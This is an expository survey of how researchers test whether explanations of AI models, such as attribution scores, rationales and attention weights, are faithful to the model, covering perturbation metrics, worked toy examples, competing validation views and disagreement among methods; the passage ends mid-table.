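# Pitfalls in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

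## What faithfulness means and why it is tested indirectly

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in terms people can follow, of why the model gave a particular output. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic (the weights), so even a model's developers usually cannot tell from them why it refused a loan or labelled a film review negative. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain models' outputs. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 of its methods for language processing alone. An explanation is called faithful if it is true of the model, and the field has no agreed way to tell whether one is.

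### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the definitions that much later work repeats. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. "Fidelity" is a common synonym for faithfulness.

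A faithful explanation can sound less plausible than a false one. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) cites a screening system for a clerk's job that rejected applicants who did not mention floor-buffing, a method of cleaning floors. Suppose a rejected applicant asks why. "Your application did not mention floor-buffing" is the faithful answer, but it sounds like a malfunction. "You have too little office experience" sounds reasonable, but it is false. Anyone who graded the answers by how sensible they seemed would accept the false one and discard the only clue that the filter was broken.

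Either property is easy to achieve without the other. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) points out that a copy of the model's weights is a completely faithful explanation that nobody can read. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case, systems in which developers train a separate text generator on human-written explanations. Its output will resemble a human explanation but is not guaranteed to match what the model did.

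An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when it is plausible, because people act on it. Lyu and colleagues cite work on recidivism, college admission and credit in which such explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must by law state its principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that if those reasons did not have to be faithful, a lender could name an innocuous one when it had actually based the decision on a protected characteristic.

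Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method's explanations to diverge from the model's process on some inputs. They therefore asked for faithfulness to be graded for a particular model, task or region of inputs, rather than judged yes or no.

### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution method gives each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for its importance to one output. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one feature, runs the model again, and uses the change in output as that feature's score. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a very small change in each feature. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simpler model to the results. Some researchers also use attention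 weights as importance scores. These are the numbers by which certain networks multiply each word's internal representation before adding the representations together.

For images, the scores form a heatmap, and a good heatmap can look odd. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) give the example of a handwritten 3. Part of the evidence for a 3 is the blank area on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. They write that a heatmap represents what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition.

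A rationale is a subset of the input offered as the reason for the output, such as three sentences of a long review. A common way to get one is to take the highest-scoring features from an attribution method. Another is to build the model in two parts, where the first selects snippets and the second produces the output from those snippets alone. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats rationales of this second kind as faithful by construction, because we know exactly which text the second part used. But this doesn't explain why the first part selected that text, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it.

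Other explanations concern the inside of the network, where mechanistic interpretability tries to identify components with a particular job, such as a group of neurons that copies earlier text. Researchers test these explanations by ablation, which replaces a component's activity with a fixed or averaged value, or by activation patching, which replaces it with activity recorded on a different input. A newer approach trains one model to describe an internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the possibility that the two models could settle on a private code, so that the reconstruction succeeds but a human reader learns nothing from the text.

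Language models can also state their own reasons, either in a justification written along with the answer or in a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a free-text justification is harder to test than a rationale because it isn't part of the input, so a tester cannot delete it and see how the model's output changes.

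### Why there is no answer key

A spam filter is easy to grade because people can sort the same mail by hand and compare. Grading an explanation this way would require a list of the model's true reasons for each output, which nobody has. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to write that list, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping human judgement out of faithfulness tests.

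A researcher with access to the network can print every weight and every intermediate number, but lacks a translation of those numbers into reasons. The explanation is supposed to be that translation, yet it isn't obvious what a correct one would look like. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's "reasoning process" is and how to compare two of them, and they found no standard answer in the literature.

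Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by working out what they should observe if the explanation were true and checking whether they do. For example, if a word was the reason for the output, deleting it should change the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* insists that the check must be capable of refuting the explanation, because otherwise passing it is not evidence of faithfulness. Even then, the test always measures a proxy. Sun notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues add that researchers typically commit to one proxy, which leaves many incompatible findings in the literature.

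*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to turn the loose definition into two testable conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires an attribution method's scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions produce. Faithfulness defined this way is relative to the chosen interventions, which makes it a weaker but probably more honest claim.

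### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

A perturbation test changes the features that an explanation calls important and measures how the model's output moves. The standard scores of this kind come from *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let x be the input and R the rationale. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it chose for the full input; the tester keeps to that class throughout. Then:

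comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the tester deletes the rationale. A large drop suggests that the output depended on the rationale, so higher is better. A negative value means that the model became more confident without it. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester deletes everything except the rationale. If the rationale carries enough information by itself, the score barely falls, so lower is better, although readers might expect the opposite from the name.

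Both scores need a definite set R. An attribution method supplies a ranking, and a tester who wants a rationale from it has to choose a cutoff. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Samek and colleagues introduced for heatmaps, avoids dependence on a single cutoff. The tester removes features in order, most important first, and averages the drop over all the steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [s(x) − s(x without its top k features)]

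A ranking that puts the influential features first makes the score fall early, which gives a larger AOPC. Samek and colleagues removed information from images by overwriting blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They overwrote the 100 top-ranked blocks of each image, about 16% of its area, and averaged over 5,040 images. DeYoung and colleagues adapted this to text by deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, and averaged sufficiency in the same way. They also reported scores for random rankings, since the size of the drop depends on the model as well as on the explanation.

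Their results show that, on real data, the more plausible of two explanation methods can score lower on faithfulness. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). The same reversal appeared on a reading-comprehension dataset and a set of commonsense questions, though LIME led on both measures on two other datasets. LIME works by altering inputs and watching the output, so it would be expected to do well on comprehensiveness, which is measured in much the same way. The safer conclusion is that agreement with people is a poor guide to what perturbation scores measure.

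*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from models trained on data containing a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in that data but that people would not regard as the reason for it. Two training methods made explanations more plausible but improved their fidelity less consistently. A third could make the model more robust to a change in the shortcut while lowering the fidelity of its explanations.

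### A model that computes "either x1 or x2"

A very small model shows what the two scores reward. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is

f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2

The third input, x3, has no effect. The model outputs 1 if at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, and removing a feature means setting it to a baseline of 0. The full input scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

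| Rationale R | f without R | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | f with R alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {x2} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {x3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {x1, x2} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rationale {x1} gets a perfect sufficiency score because the output is still 1 when only x1 is kept. Its comprehensiveness score is zero because x2 keeps the output at 1 when x1 is removed. This is the same comprehensiveness score that {x3} gets, and the model ignores x3. Leave-one-out also gives all three features an importance of zero, since removing any one of them doesn't change the output.

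Both scores are calculated correctly. Someone who offers {x1} as the reason may mean that x1 was enough for this output, which is true, or that the output depended on x1, which is false. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a rationale is not labelled with the intended meaning, and they construct a four-feature model in which the two scores rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The last row of the table also shows that the full input gets top marks on both scores although a third of it is irrelevant, so a tester who does not limit the length of a rationale can accept one that explains nothing.

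AOPC only partly helps. For the ranking x1, x2, x3, the drops after removing zero, one, two and three features are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. For x1, x3, x2, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25. But x3, x1, x2 also gets 0.25, although it ranks the useless feature first. Averaging sufficiency over the same steps gives those last two rankings different scores, which is one practical reason to report both measures.

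This kind of redundancy is common in language. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." as an example in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. If "great" is deleted, the second sentence still shows that the review is positive. If a model can use either cue, its prediction will barely change, even if it was partly based on "great".

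### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and identified three assumptions behind them, which they did not defend. The "either x1 or x2" model gives reason to doubt each assumption.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A tester who accepts this may fail a method that explains two models differently when their decisions are identical. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, the tester can also count how often its decisions match the original model's. Suppose two programs compute "either x1 or x2". One reads x1 first and reads x2 only if x1 is 0. The other does the same in the opposite order. They give the same output for every input. But when both features are 1, the first program never reads x2 and the second never reads x1, so faithful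 explanations of the two should differ. A tester relying on the model assumption would count that difference as a failure.

The prediction assumption says that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Testers use it by changing the input slightly in a way that leaves the output unchanged, for example by adding a constant to every value, and checking that the explanation also stays the same. In the small model, changing one feature at a time takes the input from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). The output is 1 throughout, but the reason for it changes from x1 to x2. Whether this counts against the assumption depends on what "similar" means, which has no natural definition when inputs can change only in whole steps. Jacovi and Goldberg mention the same difficulty for text, since a word can't be changed by a very small amount. They add that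 the assumption is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would need an enormous number of inputs.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heatmaps depend on it, and Jacovi and Goldberg also list deletion tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, under this assumption. It fails for the term x1·x2. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds nothing to the term when x2 is 0 but adds 1 when x2 is 1, so no single number can describe the importance of x1.

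Real models probably never fully satisfy any of the three assumptions, so it is easy to find a counterexample to almost any explanation method. A failed test can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the assumption behind the test does not hold for the model.

### Five recurring faults

Madsen and colleagues listed much of what goes wrong when testers put a proxy in place of the missing answer key. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, later turned such complaints into requirements for a sound test, and said they knew of no earlier test for attribution methods that met them all. Five faults recur:

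- Testers judge one explanation by another, for instance attention weights by gradient scores, when nobody has established that the second is faithful.
- They presume that the model reasons sensibly, and so mark down an explanation for naming a foolish cue that the model really did use.
- Many tests run the model on inputs or internal states that it never meets in ordinary use, where its behaviour may say little about how it normally works.
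- Some tests alter the model under study, for example by retraining it, and so return a verdict on a different model.
- Researchers carry a verdict over to other data or other models, although the same explanation method can be faithful for one and not for the next.

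## Five views of what would validate an explanation

Researchers disagree about which of these faults are serious, mostly because they disagree about what makes a good test. Five positions recur, and several of the works below draw on more than one.

### The behavioural view: change the input

On the behavioural view, an explanation is a claim about what the model would do if its input were different. If a heatmap marks the left edge of a digit as the reason for the answer "3", then scrambling the left edge should lower the model's score for "3". A tester can check this without a theory of what happens inside the network or anyone's opinion on whether the heatmap looks right. Samek and colleagues counted a region of an image as relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They deliberately used other researchers' classifiers without changing them.

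Well-regarded methods can fail such a test. Sensitivity heatmaps, which score each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would move the output, did worse than a random ordering on one of three collections of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three. Samek and colleagues had expected this result, because a sensitivity heatmap shows which changes would raise the model's score for "car", for example, rather than which parts of the image already contribute to that score. Several of them had also invented layer-wise relevance propagation, but they argue that the test does not favour it because the perturbation step does not use the method's rule for dividing up the score.

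Anyone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed has to change it and observe the output, because attribution scores may not show this. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). It proves that, for these methods, a positive score does not in general imply that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. Nor does a score of zero imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Infinitely many pairs of models share the same scores but respond to changes in the input in arbitrarily different ways.

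The view is also attractive in practice because researchers can run the same test on very different models. DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER to compare systems that produce rationales, and they offered its scores as an initial set.

### The known-answer view: start with a case where the reasons are fixed

Holders of the known-answer view want to test explanation methods on cases where the right answer is already known, as one would test a new thermometer in ice water. A perturbation score can rank two explanations, but without a known answer it cannot show that the better-scoring one is right. So they build a dataset or a model in which the important features are fixed in advance, and check whether the method finds them.

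In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that the field has many competing methods and little systematic evaluation because it lacks true attributions to compare them with. They create true attributions by modifying datasets, and report deficiencies in all three kinds of explanation they tested: saliency maps (a type of heatmap), rationales and attention weights. They recommend that developers test every new attribution method this way before deployment.

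Explanations can be tested without complete ground truth. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) controlled only relative importance, making a feature matter more to one model than to another, and checked whether the attributions differed accordingly. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to produce false positives by assigning features too much importance.

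Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that someone has to define what a correct explanation is before anyone can establish the right answer, and that the definition should depend on what users need to know. One minimal requirement they discuss is that an important feature should be statistically associated with the variable the model is meant to predict.

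This requirement can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose x1 is a blood-test reading that includes the machine's error, and x2 records the error alone. A good model computes x1 − x2, which cancels the error. x2 by itself carries no information about the disease, so a method that gives it a high score fails the requirement. But the model uses x2, so an explanation that left it out would be unfaithful. The requirement is more useful to a doctor who wants to learn about the disease than to an auditor who wants to learn about the model.

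### Testability by design: train the model for the test

Madsen and colleagues describe interpretability as divided between researchers who think only models designed to be explained can be explained and researchers who think a good enough method can explain any model after training. Madsen and colleagues think neither belief has produced many successes, and they describe a repeating cycle in which researchers propose a method and others debunk it.

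Madsen and colleagues propose instead to keep the model's architecture and change its training so that a faithfulness test becomes valid for it. A deletion test feeds the model inputs with pieces missing, which an ordinary model may never have seen. If training includes such inputs, a fall in the model's score is better evidence that the missing piece mattered. They call the result a "faithfulness measurable" model, and cite earlier work of their own and a 2021 paper by Hase and colleagues as showing that the method requires only altered copies of the training data. With such a model, a computer can also search for the explanation with the best faithfulness score, although the search is hard because words cannot be removed gradually.

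Training for a valid test is safer than training for a good score. Some researchers have trained an explanation model and a prediction model together, rewarding them for accurate predictions from the features the explanation model selects. Madsen and colleagues report the criticism that the explanation model often learns to encode the prediction in its selection. For instance, it might select a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. The prediction model could then predict perfectly from the punctuation, but a reader would learn nothing about the review.

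Making a model testable in this way requires control over its training, so an outside auditor who receives a finished model cannot do it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that companies tend to choose an off-the-shelf model first and think about explaining it later.

### The mechanism view: intervene on the inside

Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its output, and two different processes can produce identical outputs. For example, the two programs for "either x1 or x2" read the features in opposite orders but return the same output for every input, so changing the input cannot distinguish them.

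Intervening on the two programs' components will tell them apart. Suppose a tester replaces the second step of each program with a constant 0. The program that starts with x1 now gives the wrong output when only x2 is 1, but still gives the right one when only x1 is 1. The program that starts with x2 now gives the wrong output when only x1 is 1. Research on circuits, which are small groups of components that together do one job in a network, is based on this reasoning. So is causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping internal activity that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable.

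Observing a network's internals without changing them has misled researchers before. Madsen and colleagues mention pictures generated to maximally excite a single neuron, which seemed to reveal neurons for noses or dogs. Later experiments, theory and user studies found the pictures of little use for understanding what a neuron does. Madsen and colleagues also describe probing, in which researchers check whether they can recover a property such as part of speech from a network's internal activity. Some tests found equally strong correlations in untrained networks. A network can contain information without using it, so holders of the mechanism view want to change a component and see what stops working.

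Someone who holds the behavioural view might reply that a rejected loan applicant has no reason to care which of two programs ran if they agree on every input. That seems right, but in practice nobody tests every input, and knowing the mechanism could help predict what the model will do on untested ones.

### The specification view: say what the explanation claims

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining any goal of explanation. These figures are rough, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a hand-checked sample of 25 answers. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's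 quality was a difficulty in their work.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that testing without a definition cannot establish much, because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. The common forms of explanation don't make definite claims. A rationale can be read in two ways, as the "either x1 or x2" model showed, and a list of attribution scores is even more ambiguous. The scores might predict how far the output will move when each feature changes, rank the features, or only identify the top few.

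Different readings lead to different measures. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency suit the two readings of a rationale. A third measure, infidelity, treats attribution scores as numerical predictions. The tester changes the input by an amount I, multiplies each feature's change by its score φ, and adds up the results to get a predicted drop in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

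infidelity = the average, over changes I, of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. Their proof uses a model with four features, all equal to 1, and a baseline of 0. The full input scores 20. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. For infidelity, the tester uses only these four removals. The two rationale measures use each explanation's two top-scoring features.

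| Attribution scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each measure. Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of each single removal, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone score only 1 out of 20, which gives A the worst sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves features 1 and 2, so the same score of 1 gives C the best comprehensiveness. A developer who chose one of these measures by habit would also have determined which explanation came out best.

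### The faithfulness functional

To show where such measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form:

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of [ℓ(ω; s)]

Here e is the explanation, x is the input, and s is the model's score for the output being explained. A faithfulness specification consists of three choices that the tester makes. The comparison distribution ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with x, and ω is one such comparison. The assessment rule ℓ determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number.

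| Measure | Comparisons (ν) | Assessment (ℓ) | Aggregation (𝒜) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x − I, for changes I drawn from a stated distribution | −(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² | Mean |
| Sufficiency | R alone | s(R alone) − s(x) | Mean of one value |
| Comprehensiveness | x without R | s(x) − s(x without R) | Mean of one value |

The signs for infidelity and sufficiency are reversed here so that a higher number is always better. For infidelity, the tester assesses a prediction that the explanation supplies, while for the other two, the tester uses the explanation to choose how to alter the input.

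Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures this way. AOPC has the same assessment rule as comprehensiveness and differs only in its comparisons, since it removes successively larger sets of features. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in score with the sum of the removed features' attributions, so its aggregation rule is a correlation rather than a mean.

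They imposed conditions so that the form would not fit everything. A tester must not use the model's responses to choose the comparisons, and must assess each comparison using only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Where each assessment is a single number, improving one must not lower the total. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment. A rewritten measure must rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does.

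### Whether the measures disagree about the concept

One familiar reason measures might conflict is that people disagree about the concept being measured, as they do about fairness or privacy. For faithfulness, they would disagree about which facts matter. Some might require the model's internal computation to use the features the explanation names, while others might require only that the model's score fall when those features are removed. Shanklin and colleagues deny that their eight measures conflict for this reason. All eight depend on the same kind of fact, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

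The measures in the four-feature example conflict because they calculate different quantities, not because of measurement error, the other familiar account of such disagreement. Every number in the example is exact, so more data or a better approximation would not help.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness is not fully specified and that each measure fills in the rest differently, so the useful question is which specification suits the purpose of the explanation. They acknowledge that some choices are hard to classify. For example, the value that replaces a removed feature can be part of the claim in one setting and a technical detail in another.

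The argument against measurement error is convincing. The argument against a conceptual dispute is weaker, because the conditions exclude any measure that uses more than the model's scores on inputs. The eight measures that met those conditions were therefore bound to agree about which facts matter. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the functional covers only comparisons between inputs on a fixed model, and that a test that intervenes on the model itself, such as a retraining test, would need additional structure. They also limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales. The functional therefore does not settle the dispute between the behavioural and mechanism views.

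### Reasons for refusing credit

The specification view is useful only if a real setting can narrow the choices. Shanklin and colleagues apply it to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the regulation requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It does not prescribe one method of selecting them, and lenders need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

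Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons given in the notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then starts from an approved applicant's profile and switches the factors one by one to the rejected applicant's values, recording how much each switch raises the predicted risk. The effect of a switch can depend on earlier switches, so the procedure averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The notice names the factors with the largest average effects.

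Shanklin and colleagues show that the bank's procedure amounts to ranking notices by a version of faithfulness correlation. For each notice, this is the correlation, across random groups of factors, between the fall in risk when a group is reset to the approved profile and the share of the notice's reasons that the group contains. With suitable weights on the groups, the notice with the strongest correlation is the one the bank's procedure would send. The bank's choices are easier to question in this form, and Shanklin and colleagues examine two of them, both about the comparisons.

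One is the choice of approved profile. The bank's researchers considered several, but their illustration used a favourable one, at the 75th percentile on each feature. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting supports using a profile close to the approval threshold. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and to show the applicant where it fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

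The other choice, how to treat factors that act together, is harder to settle. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The averaging assigns the 4 points to whichever of the two interacting factors switches later. Each switches later in half of the orders, so each gets 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

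The bank could instead rank each factor by the effect of correcting it alone. But this method, leave-one-out, would show no effect for either of two bad factors if each was enough for the penalty. The bank's method has the advantage of dividing a joint effect without counting it twice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender would have to justify putting that advantage ahead of helping applicants to find errors. They don't offer a replacement rule, and they leave the assessment and aggregation rules to future work. So the setting gives more guidance than the word "faithful" alone, with good grounds for one choice, but it leaves at least one other open.

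### Where the views part

The five views lead to different answers on seven questions:

- Can one explanation validate another? A holder of the behavioural view might accept leave-one-out scores as a reference, because they come from changing the input. On the known-answer view, a method has to pass a test of its own before it can serve as a reference.
- May a tester presume that the model reasons sensibly? Samek and colleagues wanted heatmaps to show whatever the classifier relies on, but the association requirement that Haufe and colleagues discuss counts against a method that names x2 in the blood-test model.
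- If a method recovers a planted answer, does that count for anything on an ordinary model? Zhou and colleagues would make it a condition of deployment, while others may doubt that a model built for the test resembles the one in use.
- When deleting a feature changes the output, is the cause the missing information or the strangeness of the input that remains? Samek and colleagues were content with random replacement, but Madsen and colleagues want the model to have trained on incomplete inputs.
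- Is it still the same model after someone has retrained it or overwritten its internal activity? The mechanism view needs the answer to be yes for the interventions it relies on.
- What could test the reasons that a language model states in its own words? A sentence can make a more definite claim than a heatmap, but it does not mark out features for a tester to delete.
- How far does a verdict carry? A benchmark is most useful if its results hold for the next dataset and the next model, whereas a faithfulness specification ties the verdict to one claim and one set of comparisons.

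## Whether one explanation can validate another

Agreement with a reference explanation shows faithfulness only if someone has already established that the reference is faithful, and nobody has done this for ordinary models. Suppose a tester wants to know whether attention weights faithfully explain a film-review classifier. She computes gradient scores for the same reviews and finds that the two methods rank the words very differently. The attention weights, the gradient scores, or both may be unfaithful. If the rankings had matched, both methods could still have made the same mistake.

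### Attention weights against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the best-known comparison of this kind. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's outputs, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each test input, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

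Their main models were BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions. For comparison, they also trained simpler models that process each word separately and then take a weighted average. The table gives the mean tau for some of their datasets, with a range where the mean differed between classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
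|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Attention agreed only weakly with either measure in the BiLSTMs, but much more closely with gradients in the averaging models. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a BiLSTM's internal state for one word also carries information about the surrounding words, so a large weight on "film" may reflect the word "awful" next to it.

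They considered whether the low figures were only noise. Most words in a long text hardly matter, and their arbitrary order could pull tau towards zero. But the same noise should also affect the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and on average those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. (Jain and Wallace also altered the attention weights directly, which raises the separate question of whether the altered model is still the one under study.)

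Jain and Wallace wrote that they did not consider gradients or leave-one-out to be "ground truth", and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective. They still thought that poor agreement with several measures should worry anyone who used attention as an explanation.

### What low agreement could mean

Madsen and colleagues think the caveat invalidates the test. Because the reference measures may themselves be unfaithful, neither a correlation nor the lack of one is evidence about faithfulness. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, came to a similar view by asking what would follow if agreement were a valid standard. They compared attention with five attribution methods on 500 inputs from each of five datasets: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input,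 while DeepLIFT traces the difference from a baseline output back through the network.

Tau averaged 0.27 between the attribution methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention. Agreement depended heavily on the model. Among the attribution methods, tau averaged 0.43 for a BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network used in current language models). On film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. A tester who used either method to check the other would have passed it on the BiLSTM and failed it on DistilBERT, without learning which method was wrong.

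If agreement were a valid test, at most one of these methods could be close to the truth for DistilBERT, since two rankings close to the truth would resemble each other. But Neely and colleagues doubt that a single true ranking exists. A ranking describes only a narrow part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together make a pair of sentences contradictory, it is unclear which should come first.

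Disagreement is probably more informative than Madsen and colleagues allow. If two rankings are meant to measure the same property of the same model but put two words in opposite orders, at least one is wrong about those words. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, which divide an output among the features by a fixed rule, yet the average tau between their rankings was only 0.28. If both are meant to approximate the same values, at least one does so poorly. Neely and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that users cannot treat the two as interchangeable.

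### The verdict depends on the reference

A tester who relies on agreement also has to choose which method to use as the reference. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features and is used to predict whether they are at high risk of reoffending. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. But the methods in each pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. SmoothGrad would therefore pass and integrated gradients would fail if plain gradients were the reference, and the results would be reversed if gradient × input were the reference.

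These disagreements are a practical problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal for which two explanations gave bankruptcy opposite signs. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that the participant either chose between explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

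### Two pairs that agree perfectly

Even perfect agreement can mislead, as it does with the "either x1 or x2" model. As before, f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2, all three features are 1, and the baseline is 0. The inputs are always 0 or 1, but gradient methods can evaluate the formula at values in between.

The gradient for x1 is 1 − x2, which is 0 when x2 = 1. The gradient for x2 is 1 − x1, which is also 0, and the gradient for x3 is always 0. Leave-one-out also gives 0 for all three inputs.

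Integrated gradients follows a straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). At a fraction t of the way along it, every feature equals t and the gradient for x1 is 1 − t. The score for x1 is the average of 1 − t as t goes from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for x2 and 0 for x3.

Shapley values average each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added, as the bank's procedure for credit notices does. Whichever of x1 and x2 comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

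| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
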